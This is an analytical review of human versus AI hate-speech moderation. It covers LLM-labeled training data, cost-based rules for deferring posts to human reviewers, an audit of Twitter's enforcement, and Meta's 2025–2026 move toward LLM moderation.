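With the same number of labels, classifiers trained on human labels and on GPT-5.2 labels performed about equally well, except for ModernGBERT. GPT-5.2 had a clearer advantage, on three of the four classifiers, when it supplied 6.5 times as many labels at about a tenth of the cost. People could supply that many labels too, but this would cost about $2,050 at the study's rates. When Qwen3.5, an open-weight LLM, labeled the full set, the resulting classifiers were roughly as good as the human-trained ones.

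The two questions mattered for GPT-5.2 as well. When given a single question, it called 30% of the comments anti-immigrant, compared with 22% when given two. It seems to have treated any negative comment that mentioned immigration as hostile. Even with two questions, it labeled 49 percentage points more of the comments about border control as anti-immigrant than people did. Classifiers trained on its labels were also more confident when they were wrong, giving a probability above 90% in 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels.

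Measuring these errors required human votes. The score of 0.771 measures how well a classifier predicted the crowdworkers' majority view, so people set the standard even where an LLM supplied all the training labels. Hakimi and colleagues also conclude that people remain essential for evaluation. Their crowdworkers were mostly white and all lived in Germany, and the researchers did not select them for a range of political views. A panel of recent immigrants might have set a different standard, which could have changed the ranking of the classifiers.

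The study also provides little evidence about whether a model can represent disagreement. The researchers repeated the comparison with scores that took account of split votes, and the same three classifiers did better with GPT-5.2's labels. This shows only that the result doesn't depend on majority voting. The researchers did not test whether any model could predict which comments would divide people, or who would be on each side.

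### For and against simulated judges

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for simulation in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They argue that LLMs can estimate a group's overall opinion better than human annotators can, even annotators who belong to the group, partly because the LLMs' answers vary less.

Suppose 70% of a group would call a post hateful, and an LLM puts the figure at 55%. Asking one member yields only a yes or a no, which is a very poor estimate of 70%. An estimate from nine members would typically be off by about 15 percentage points, the same as the LLM's, and one from 100 members by less than 5. In this case, a platform that can afford to ask only two or three people about each post would learn more about the group's opinion from the LLM.

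This works only while the LLM's error stays small, and repetition doesn't reduce it. If an LLM's estimate of how hateful a minority finds attacks on it is 15 points too low on every post, the platform will be too lenient on all of them. The results of Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that such errors are most likely for minority groups. The argument is also about a group's average opinion, so it gives no reason to trust a simulation of a particular person.

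Simulated jurors' judgments can also diverge from people's real opinions. The simulated juries are based on ratings from 2021 or earlier, so if a community has since reclaimed a slur, the model will still predict that members of that community object to it. People also revise their opinions after hearing other people's, but simulated jurors never discuss a case.

A platform can detect drift by periodically asking people to judge a random sample of recent posts and comparing their answers with the model's predictions. If the model normally predicts 75% of individual votes correctly, a sample of 1,000 votes would be enough to measure its current accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. Those votes would cost about $83 at the rate Hakimi and colleagues paid. If accuracy has fallen, the platform can retrain the model on the new votes.

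The sample has to include enough people from each group the platform wants to represent. If only 100 of the votes come from Muslim users, the margin of error for them is more than 8 points, and the model could become much worse for them before anyone noticed. Some participants should be new, because a model can do well on familiar annotators and badly on everyone else. Some should judge the same posts twice. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, people changed about a quarter of their answers on offensive language within two weeks. At that rate, even a perfect model of someone's stable opinions would miss about 15% of their answers, and a platform might mistake those errors for drift.

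Sampling does not address consent. Someone who rated 20 comments for a research project did not agree to have a model vote in their name on millions of posts under rules they have never seen, and they can't resign or explain a vote. This objection applies in part to ordinary classifiers, which also learn from annotators' labels, but it is more serious for a simulated jury because the platform can cite the jurors' identities to justify its decisions, as in "most of the women on the jury found this acceptable". Gordon and colleagues acknowledge related risks, including that a platform may use the jury to evade blame and that private facts about jurors, such as their sexual orientation, may leak.

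A platform could ask annotators for permission when it recruits them, then use the periodic samples to show them how their simulated versions vote and let them correct the votes or withdraw. That would answer much of the objection for jurors modeled on real annotators, though their consent wouldn't entitle them to speak for their whole group. It wouldn't work for persona prompting, which doesn't model particular people whose permission the platform could ask.

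## When should a model hand a post to a person?

A platform can afford to have people check only a fraction of its posts, so it needs a deferral rule, which determines when the model passes a post to a person instead of deciding it. Most of these rules assume that each post has a right decision and that the person is likely to make it.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Suppose that removing a harmless post costs 4, leaving a hateful one up costs 6, and having a person review a post costs 1. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. A classifier gives each post a probability p of being hateful, and its probabilities are accurate, so 30% of the posts it scores at 0.3 really are hateful. The average cost of each option is:

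- **Remove:** 4 × (1 − p)
- **Keep:** 6 × p
- **Review, if the reviewer is always right:** 1

If p is the probability that a post is hate speech, removing the post has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when 4 × (1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 0.75. Keeping it has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when 6 × p is below 1, which means p is below about 0.17. Posts in between go to a person. Review reduces expected loss the most when p is 0.40, where removing and keeping the post both have an expected loss of 2.4.

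The platform should review a wider range of posts when mistakes cost more. If both kinds of mistake cost ten times as much and a review still costs 1, it should review every post whose probability of being hate speech is between about 0.02 and 0.98.

The rule fails if the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Suppose only 60% of the posts it scores at 0.9 are hateful. The platform expects an average loss of 0.4 per post removed, but the actual average is 1.6, so a person should have reviewed these posts.

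### When reviewers make mistakes or disagree

Reviewers also get posts wrong. If they err at the same rate e on hateful and harmless posts, a review costs:

1 + e × (6p + 4(1 − p))

| Reviewer's error rate | Keep below | Review between | Remove above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17 | 0.17 and 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.24 and 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.32 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.40 | Never | 0.40 |

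An error rate of 20% is not extreme, since two reviewers who made independent mistakes at that rate would disagree on 32% of posts, and the Reddit moderators whom Gordon and colleagues describe disagreed on 29% of removed posts. Adding reviewers doesn't help with these values, because three reviews add a loss of 3, while the average loss from deciding without any review is never more than 2.4.

This calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake. Suppose instead that 60% of users sincerely find a post hateful, 40% sincerely don't, and the model predicts this split correctly. If the costs fall on the users who disagree with the decision, removing the post costs 1.6 (4 × 0.4) and keeping it costs 3.6 (6 × 0.6). A randomly chosen reviewer would remove it 60% of the time, for an average cost of 2.4, plus 1 for the review. The total of 3.4 is more than twice the cost of removing the post automatically.

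Under these assumptions, a single reviewer can never do better than the automatic decision with the lower expected loss, because the reviewer's verdict is a random draw from a split of opinion that the platform already knows. Review is worth paying for when the reviewer has information the model lacks.

### Asking users what mistakes cost

The values of 4, 6 and 1 are close to those Lammerts and colleagues obtained by surveying social media users. They recruited 24 people for a pilot and 136 for the main survey. Each participant saw 40 tweets, half of them hateful, and learned how a fictional platform, SocialNet, had handled each one. For some tweets, the software's confidence was low, so a moderator would check the post within 24 hours while it stayed visible.

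Half the participants in the main survey rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each decision by choosing any positive number they liked. This method, called magnitude estimation, is meant to capture ratios, so someone who objects to one decision twice as strongly as to another should give it a number twice as large. The researchers put everyone's answers on a common scale from −100 to 100.

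| SocialNet's decision | Value to users |
|---|---|
| Leaves a harmless post alone | +36.32 |
| Flags a hateful post | +18.15 |
| Passes a post to a moderator | −4.82 |
| Flags a harmless post | −16.69 |
| Misses a hateful post | −28.08 |

Participants objected more to missed hate speech than to wrongly flagged posts. The paper's discussion gives the opposite order, but its figures and Lammerts's thesis support this one. Participants considered a wrong flag about 3.5 times as bad as handing the post to a person, and a miss 5.8 times as bad. If only these judgments count, the model should flag posts with a probability of being hate speech above 0.71, leave those below 0.17, and hand the rest to a person.

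Lammerts and colleagues tested three classifiers on two sets of tweets, looking for the confidence threshold below which deferring a tweet to a person would give users the most value. When they counted the benefit of correct decisions, the best policy in five of the six tests was to defer nothing. When they set that benefit to zero, arguing that preventing harm matters more, the best policy was to defer 20% to 32% of tweets from the source the classifiers had learned from. Accuracy on the remaining tweets was 92% to 93%, up from about 85% on all of them. For tweets from a different source, the best policy was to defer at least 98%.

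The policy of deferring no posts depends on a questionable choice to credit the software for a correct decision but give no separate credit for a moderator's correct decision a day later. If both deserve the same credit, the moderator is always right, and the −4.82 for deferral reflects only the wait, the same survey answers would support sending every post scored between about 0.10 and 0.91 to a moderator.

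The survey has limits. Participants agreed closely about how bad missed hate speech was (alpha 0.92), but they agreed less about deferral than chance would predict (−0.31). Lammerts reports that for three of the 40 tweets, at least 40% of participants rejected the label that the researchers treated as correct. SocialNet ranked flagged posts lower instead of removing them, because a pilot that mentioned removal had produced low agreement. Users might object more strongly if a platform wrongly deleted a post than if it wrongly ranked one lower.

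### Learning where a reviewer does better

Reviewers may be better at judging some kinds of post than others, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for this. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a rule that does. If all mistakes are equally bad and review carries no penalty, their rule is to defer a post whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right about it.

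Suppose a model is 70% sure of its verdict on two posts in different dialects, and the reviewer is right about 90% of posts in one dialect and 60% in the other. A confidence threshold would treat the two posts alike, but a rule that compares the model's confidence with the reviewer's accuracy defers only the post in the dialect the reviewer understands better. The rule can also include the cost of review. If a mistake costs 1 and a review costs 0.25, deferring that post has an expected cost of 0.35 (0.10 + 0.25), compared with 0.30 for accepting the model's verdict, so the model should decide it.

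To learn the rule, developers need posts with both a correct label and the reviewer's own label. They add a "defer" output to the model's usual ones and train it to minimize:

loss = − log p(correct label) − r × log p(defer)

Here r is 1 if the reviewer labeled the post correctly and 0 if not. Training therefore makes the model more likely to defer the kinds of posts that the reviewer usually gets right. A new post goes to the reviewer if "defer" scores at least as high as every label.

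Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on 24,783 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A program simulated the human reviewer, giving the correct label with a fixed probability and otherwise guessing. In one version, that probability was 75% for tweets that appeared to be in African American English and 90% for the rest. The combined system was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the classifier alone. A simpler method, which separately estimates how reliable the model and the reviewer are and compares the two, reached 92.4%, too small a gap to call a real difference. The test provides little evidence about human reviewers, whose errors depend on far more than dialect.

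Handing posts to reviewers can also worsen a model's bias instead of correcting it. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African American English at a rate 23 percentage points higher than other tweets. For a simulated reviewer that was equally accurate on both, the gap was 3 points. When the simpler method combined the two, the gap grew to 45 points. One possible reason is that the classifier deferred harmless tweets in other kinds of English, which the reviewer then cleared, but was too confident about harmless tweets in the dialect to defer them. Mozannar and Sontag did not test this explanation, and their own method did not significantly reduce the gap.

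Later methods, which Jie (2025) reviews in *Learning to Collaborate*, can choose among several reviewers with different strengths. This could help a platform send a post with a reclaimed slur to someone who knows how the community uses it. But the system learns from labels treated as correct. If those labels come from majority votes, it will learn which reviewers side with the majority and stop sending contested posts to the others.

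### Deciding in advance where to trust the model

People can also set the limits of automation before any posts arrive. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call this "conditional delegation" in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. In their version, a person searches for a word, checks how the model labels comments containing it, and decides whether to trust the model on them. The resulting rule reports a comment if it contains the word and the model labels it toxic. Comments that match no rule are left to some other process or, as in their experiment, ignored.

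Lai and colleagues asked 240 crowdworkers to write at least ten rules each. Some had no model and wrote the simpler rules many Reddit moderators already use, which report every comment containing a given word. Half of the workers worked on comments from Wikipedia, the source of the model's training data, and half on comments from Reddit, where the model performed much worse.

On both sites, delegation rules gave higher precision than the model alone. On Wikipedia, they also beat word-only rules. One of the most useful words there was "you", because the model could usually distinguish a personal attack from an ordinary remark to another editor. On Reddit, delegation rules did no better than word-only rules, partly because a few slurs were reliable signs of abuse by themselves.

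This approach saves much labor because one decision can cover thousands of comments, but nobody considers the circumstances of any particular comment. One of the model's false alarms on Reddit was a complaint from a Pakistani user who had been banned for using a slur against Pakistanis and did not find the word offensive. A rule based on that word would treat this user like someone who used it as an insult.

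### Confident models and divided readers

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. "Data uncertainty" arises because annotators label the same comment differently. "Model uncertainty" comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example when a comment contains a new misspelling. More training data can reduce model uncertainty, but it won't resolve disagreement among annotators.

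A platform can train ten versions of a model and compare their scores to separate posts that divide people from posts unlike those in the training data. If all ten versions give a post a probability of 0.6, they have probably learned that such posts divide people. If five give 0.95 and five give 0.25, the average is still 0.6, but the scores differ because the versions haven't been trained on enough similar posts. Kivlichan and colleagues choose comments for review by calculating p × (1 − p) from the average, which gives 0.24 in both cases. A platform that uses this score can't tell whether it needs a better-informed reviewer or a larger panel.

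Deferral based on confidence has different results depending on whether readers agree:

| | Readers agree | Readers are divided |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is confident** | The model decides, usually correctly | The model decides, and nobody notices that the post was contested |
| **Model is unsure** | A reviewer can settle the case easily | A reviewer gives one side's opinion |

The top right cell, where annotators disagree but the model is confident, is the most serious problem for the argument that disagreement calls for human involvement. Training on gold labels can produce such cases because it rewards confidence in the majority's label, however close the vote was. If the model gives such a post a 0.95 probability of being hate speech, the cost rule removes it without review. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that models may also be confidently wrong about reclaimed words and counterspeech,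 because they have learned to associate certain words with abuse.

Sending reviewers the posts that people are predicted to disagree about would catch some of these cases, although the models Zhang and Çöltekin trained to predict this tended to miss the most divisive posts. Platforms could also have people check a random sample of the model's confident decisions. Either way, a post that divides people over values would need more than one reviewer.

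### Which posts are worth a reviewer's time?

Kivlichan and colleagues also tested whether reviewing the posts a model is unsure about works better than reviewing those it scores as most toxic. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from news sites. They simulated a moderator who reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and was always right.

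Reviewing comments whose classification was uncertain gave better overall results than reviewing those with the highest toxicity scores, on both sites and at every level of review. A comment with a very high toxicity score is usually toxic, so a moderator who checks it mostly confirms the model's classification. The choice of comments to review affected results more than the choice of classifier.

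If the moderator is always right, the gain in accuracy from review is the share of comments reviewed multiplied by the model's error rate on those comments. Suppose a model is right on 92% of all comments, and a moderator reviews 5% of them, on which the model is wrong 40% of the time. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, to 94%. If the moderator is wrong on 20% of the reviewed comments, the gain is only one point (5% × (0.40 − 0.20)), and if the moderator is wrong on 40%, there is no gain. Comments the model is uncertain about are probably harder than average for people too, so an estimate based on a moderator's overall error rate may overstate the gain.

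### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

Models can give reviewers information as well as choose posts for them. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainability and Hate Speech* with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant words highlighted and labeled, such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison".

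Showing moderators the rule did not change their speed. Highlights saved them 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time of about 18 seconds, enough to review roughly 95 more posts in six hours. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on hateful posts with deliberately wrong explanations. However, only 10% of the posts were hateful and had a wrong explanation, and the researchers wrote or checked the explanations themselves. They considered the best model then available too inaccurate to use, so the result shows what good explanations can do, not how much real software would have helped moderators at the time.

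Less experienced people may be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite research in which wrong explanations persuaded crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hate speech. They caution that crowdworkers often change their answers anyway, as Abercrombie and colleagues found. Lai and colleagues saw a similar problem when they showed some workers a list of the words the model relied on most. On Reddit, the rules these workers wrote were less precise as a set than word-only rules, probably because the list steered them toward a common swear word that people there often use harmlessly.

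In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit. They recruited 100 people through a crowdworking site and asked each of them to judge about 63 posts with different kinds of help, including highlights from a model trained on GPT-4o's annotations.

| Help shown | People's accuracy | Average time per post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 27 seconds |
| Words that express hateful intent | 79% | 33 seconds |
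| Random words, presented as intent | 66% | 38 seconds |
| Words that name a group | 68% | 34 seconds |
| The classifier's confidence | 71% | 32 seconds |
| Random confidence scores | 67% | 34 seconds |

People did better with intent highlights than they did alone, and better than the classifier, which was right 70% of the time. Unlike the Snapchat moderators, they became slower but more accurate. They also rated random confidence scores about as highly as real ones, so a platform can't count on reviewers to notice when a displayed score is meaningless.

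The posts were unusually clear-cut, though, because the researchers kept only those on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed before the experiment. This makes accuracy easier to measure but leaves out many contested posts. On those, highlighting a phrase as hateful might lead reviewers to agree with each other without making them better informed.

### Are people and AI better together?

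Explanations are part of a broader kind of collaboration, in which AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. They expressed differences in units of standard deviation (Hedges' g) to compare results across tasks.

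Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. AI usually helped people, but organizations that cared only about the measured result would on average have done better to use just the person or just the AI, whichever did better alone.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate this:

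| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI. For example, people who are worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews will often overrule it when it is right. If the same holds for hate speech, showing reviewers a model's classification will help most where they already judge posts better than the model does, for instance because they know the slang or the politics behind a post.

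In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update that covers only generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the results of 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The agents may have misread some experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

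Neither analysis is specifically about hate speech, and both provide more evidence about advice than about deferral. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. These had better results on average, but three experiments are too few to be sure. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labor did better than the rest. This modestly supports giving people and models different posts to decide, though the researchers caution that other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

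Both analyses also depend on how each experiment measured good performance. In a hate speech experiment that uses majority labels, a reviewer who overrules the model to side with the minority lowers the score, even if the platform brought in reviewers to give minority views more weight. A platform that wants reviewers mainly to catch errors can use such a score, but it should test the model alone, the reviewers alone, and the two together. Most experiments don't report how the model performs alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 update included that measurement.

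## What does human review achieve on a large platform?

In most experiments on human review, people judge every post in a fixed set. On a large platform, most posts never reach a reviewer, so the effect of human review depends on both how many hateful posts reviewers see and how well they judge them. The most detailed public evidence comes from Tonneau and colleagues' audit of Twitter (now X).

### One day on Twitter

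The audit draws on an archive of all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted over 24 hours starting on September 21, 2022. Tonneau and colleagues sampled original tweets in eight languages, and from four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. For each of these 12 groups, they picked 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 in proportion to the likes, replies and shares each received within about ten minutes of posting. Three native speakers then labeled each of the 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own policy.

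Hateful tweets made up 0.29% of tweets on average, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. The eight languages together had about 225,000 hateful tweets a day. Someone who read 200 tweets a day would see roughly one hateful tweet every two days.

The estimate depends heavily on the definition of hate. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) used tweets from the same day and put the average at 0.7%. They counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", which Twitter's policy did not cover. This broader definition probably explains most of the difference.

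In February 2023, five months after the tweets were posted, the researchers checked which were still online:

| Random tweets in the eight languages | Number | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 706 | 20.4% |
| Hateful and violent | 60 | 20.0% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50.0% |
| Scams | 147 | 56.5% |

About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. They were only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to be gone than similar harmless tweets, depending on the statistical model. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. The 20.4% may also overstate how much Twitter removed. Account suspensions explain 8.6 points of it, and the rest are deletions of individual tweets, which either Twitter or the tweet's author could have made.

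These results describe Twitter's moderation as a whole. The data don't show which tweets a person reviewed, so we can't tell whether reviewers misjudged hateful tweets or never saw them.

The audit also covers only one day on Twitter, now X, shortly before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the enforcement to the previous management, whose moderation team stayed for about a month after the tweets appeared. X's rules and staffing have changed since. Leaked documents that the researchers cite suggest that Facebook's removal rate was also low, at about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

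### Software ranks tweets better than it judges them

Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether software could do the job alone. The best conventional classifier in all eight languages was Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxic comments. They measured it by average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.003 here because hate is so rare. Perspective's scores ranged from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French, with 0.11 in English. No threshold gave it both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision.

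Hate is so rare that any model has little room for error. A million tweets include 2,900 hateful ones. To find 90% of them and be right about 90% of the tweets it flags, a model can wrongly flag only 290 of the other 997,100 tweets, or about three in 10,000.

Newer models are better, but it is unclear how much better they would be on ordinary tweets. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, on four research datasets. Its macro-F1 was 0.98 on HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to probe classifiers, but 0.68 on comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Between 24% and 69% of the posts in these datasets were hateful, so the scores are a weak guide to performance on a platform where 0.29% of posts are. In *HateDay*, older models had an average precision of 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on real tweets. Part of that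 drop occurred because average precision falls when hate is rarer, but the models also confused hateful tweets with merely offensive ones.

Triage requires less of a model, because the hateful tweets only have to rank near the top. About half of them fell within the top 3.2% of scores. Out of a million tweets, staff who reviewed the 32,000 with the highest scores would find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in every 22 they read, compared with one in 345 if they read tweets at random.

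Reading those 32,000 tweets once takes 320 hours at 100 tweets an hour. Having three people read each one takes 960 hours, which at $20 an hour costs $19,200, or about $13 for each hateful tweet found. The remaining 1,450 hateful tweets are scattered among the other 968,000, about one in 668, so without a better ranking, finding each one would take about 30 times as much reading.

### What more reviewers could prevent

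Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of triage for a whole platform. The number of tweets that staff can review in a day is:

tweets reviewed = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviews per tweet

With 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three reviews per tweet, each moderator accounts for about 267 tweets. To decide which tweets staff should see first, the researchers combined the classifier's score with early engagement:

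priority = hate score × log(1 + likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes)

This favors tweets that many people are likely to see. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes, and the most popular 11% received 80% of the engagement. A platform can therefore prevent most exposure to hate without reviewing most hateful tweets. The researchers measured exposure by this early engagement, which is a rough proxy for how many people saw a tweet.

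One study took the number of moderators for each language from a 2023 company filing and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. With that staff, human review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages with reported figures. Most of the benefit was in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained almost unmoderated.

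Reaching 80% in all eight languages would take far more people:

| Goal | Reviews per tweet | Moderators | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

Twitter's revenue in 2021 was $5.08 billion, so 7.9% of that is about $400 million a year in wages alone. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would cost 1.3% of revenue, well below the maximum fine of 10% under the UK's Online Safety Act. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits.

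### Reviewers who never make mistakes

The simulation assumes that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they see, and it doesn't count harmless tweets they remove by mistake. Paying for three reviews instead of one therefore triples the cost without changing the result for a given set of tweets. The 24.5% and the 80% measure how much exposure comes from hateful tweets that reach a reviewer, which is the most that review could prevent.

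The audit's own labels suggest how much lower the real figure might be. Tonneau and colleagues report the original votes for 423 hateful tweets. All three annotators had called 103 of them hateful, two had called 151 hateful, and only one had called the other 169 hateful. A majority vote would have caught 254 of the 423, or 60%. If reviewers did no better, the reported staff would prevent about 15% of exposure instead of 24.5%, and the larger workforce 48% instead of 80%.

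This is probably too pessimistic. Each annotator worked through about 45,000 tweets, nearly all of them harmless, and may have missed hate that a reviewer would notice when one tweet in 22 is hateful. The highest-ranked tweets may also be easier to judge.

But for the 169 tweets with a single "hateful" vote, two of three trained native speakers had not chosen that label even with the policy in front of them. The first author checked every tweet with at least one "hateful" vote, and annotators discussed tweets on which all three had chosen different labels. The final label was then treated as correct. Some of the outvoted annotators were surely right and their colleagues careless. In other cases the policy may have allowed both readings, and the simulation treats a reviewer who would have kept the tweet up as if they had agreed to remove it.

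Wrongful removals could be a bigger concern. The top 32,000 tweets include about 30,550 that are not hateful. A reviewer who wrongly removed 5% of those would take down about 1,530 harmless tweets, more than the 1,450 hateful tweets in the set. Three reviewers who made mistakes independently at that rate and decided by majority vote would wrongly remove only about 220. But if they all misread the policy in the same way, for example by treating insults as hate speech, voting would correct very few of their mistakes.

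The audit's comparison between people and models is also uneven, because GPT-5.1 judged every tweet while the simulated reviewers saw only those at the top of the ranking. The classifier in the earlier example, which flags 80% of hateful tweets and 1% of the rest, had a precision of 19%. Used only on the top 32,000 tweets, it would flag 1,160 hateful tweets and about 306 others, for a precision of 79%. Tweets near the top that aren't hateful are often still offensive, which makes them harder to judge. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them, its precision would fall to 43%. Tonneau and colleagues didn't test an LLM as a second reviewer of top-ranked tweets, but Meta has been using LLMs for much the same job.

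### Meta's changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Meta narrowed its hate speech rules, adding an exception that permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. It also began to focus its own searches for violations on illegal content and the most severe cases, such as terrorism and fraud. By August, the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

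A platform can reduce its mistakes this much without judging any post more accurately. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts a day, 100 of them by mistake, and then drops a rule that accounted for 400 of the removals and 60 of the mistakes. Mistakes fall by 60%, from 100 to 40 a day. The other 340 posts removed under that rule now stay up, but they don't count as missed violations because they no longer break any rule. Meta did not say how much of its improvement came from better decisions and how much from enforcing less.

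In March 2026, Meta announced a move away from outside contractors, who do much of its human review. Over the next few years, it would introduce more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods (Meta, 2026). People would still design and evaluate the systems and make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against the loss of an account. In one early result, an AI system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of the early results Meta listed concerned hate speech, which takes more interpretation to identify than a fake login page does.

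By June, LLMs had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarized in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta aimed to have AI handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. heise adds that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals, so human judgments still shape the results even when nobody reads the post.

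### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

In November 2026, Meta told The Guardian that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). But The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports the same two figures, citing the Financial Times's June report, and attributes them to tests since March. The figures are therefore no evidence that the systems improved or maintained their performance as Meta gave them more work.

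The 13% is a relative figure, and Meta did not publish the error rates behind it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. If human reviewers removed 1,000 posts with that precision, about 90 of the removals would be mistakes. An AI system that made 13% fewer mistakes would still make about 78.

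Meta has also described its errors in a way that makes them look much rarer. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced in a quarter. That is a percentage of everything posted, most of which was never at risk of removal. Users produced hundreds of billions of items, so 0.1% could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

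Neither test figure is specific to hate speech. For hate speech, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how common violations are, how many posts the company acted on, how many it found before users reported them, how many of its decisions users appealed, and how many posts it restored. The report doesn't give an error rate, and the count of restored posts includes only mistakes that somebody appealed or Meta noticed.

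The figures also aren't broken down by language. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this doesn't show how accurate they are in each language. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 in English and 20 in other languages. If AI cuts the English mistakes to 57 but raises the others to 30, the total falls by 13% even though mistakes in other languages rise by 50%.

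Meta did not say who decided what counted as a mistake. If Meta treated the majority's answer as correct, every reviewer in the minority on a contested post would count as mistaken. A model could then make fewer mistakes just by always predicting the majority's answer, without understanding the posts any better than the outvoted reviewers did.

Changes to how people label posts can also affect Meta's published numbers. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which the company attributed to new training and procedures for reviewers. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the measurement system misses the same hate speech as the enforcement system, the statistics will count that speech as harmless.

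### Staff accounts and outside tests

Meta employees gave The Guardian a very different account in November. As Harrison Dupré recounts, they said that the AI systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Users found it harder than before to get such decisions fixed, and some employees who tried to raise problems found that the responsible team no longer existed. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional and said that users could appeal.

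The employees were anonymous, and their number is unclear. People who handle complaints see the failures and rarely the routine successes, and some may fear for their jobs. Even so, their account is compatible with Meta's figures. An average can improve while results in particular languages get worse, and a system that makes fewer mistakes can still be worse for the people it affects if nobody is available to correct the mistakes that remain.

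Outside tests suggest that a lot of hate speech remains on Meta's platforms, but they don't isolate the effect of replacing reviewers. In January and February 2026, researchers from the Anti-Defamation League, a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts on Instagram that they considered violations. Instagram removed 7% of this material, according to Israel National News. The researchers chose and judged the cases themselves, and some of the material may have stayed up because Meta disagreed with them about what its rules forbid.

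The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports a similar dispute. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that racist and gendered abuse jumped after Meta relaxed its policies. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. Both could be right, because a measure based on the new rules would not count abuse that those rules permit.

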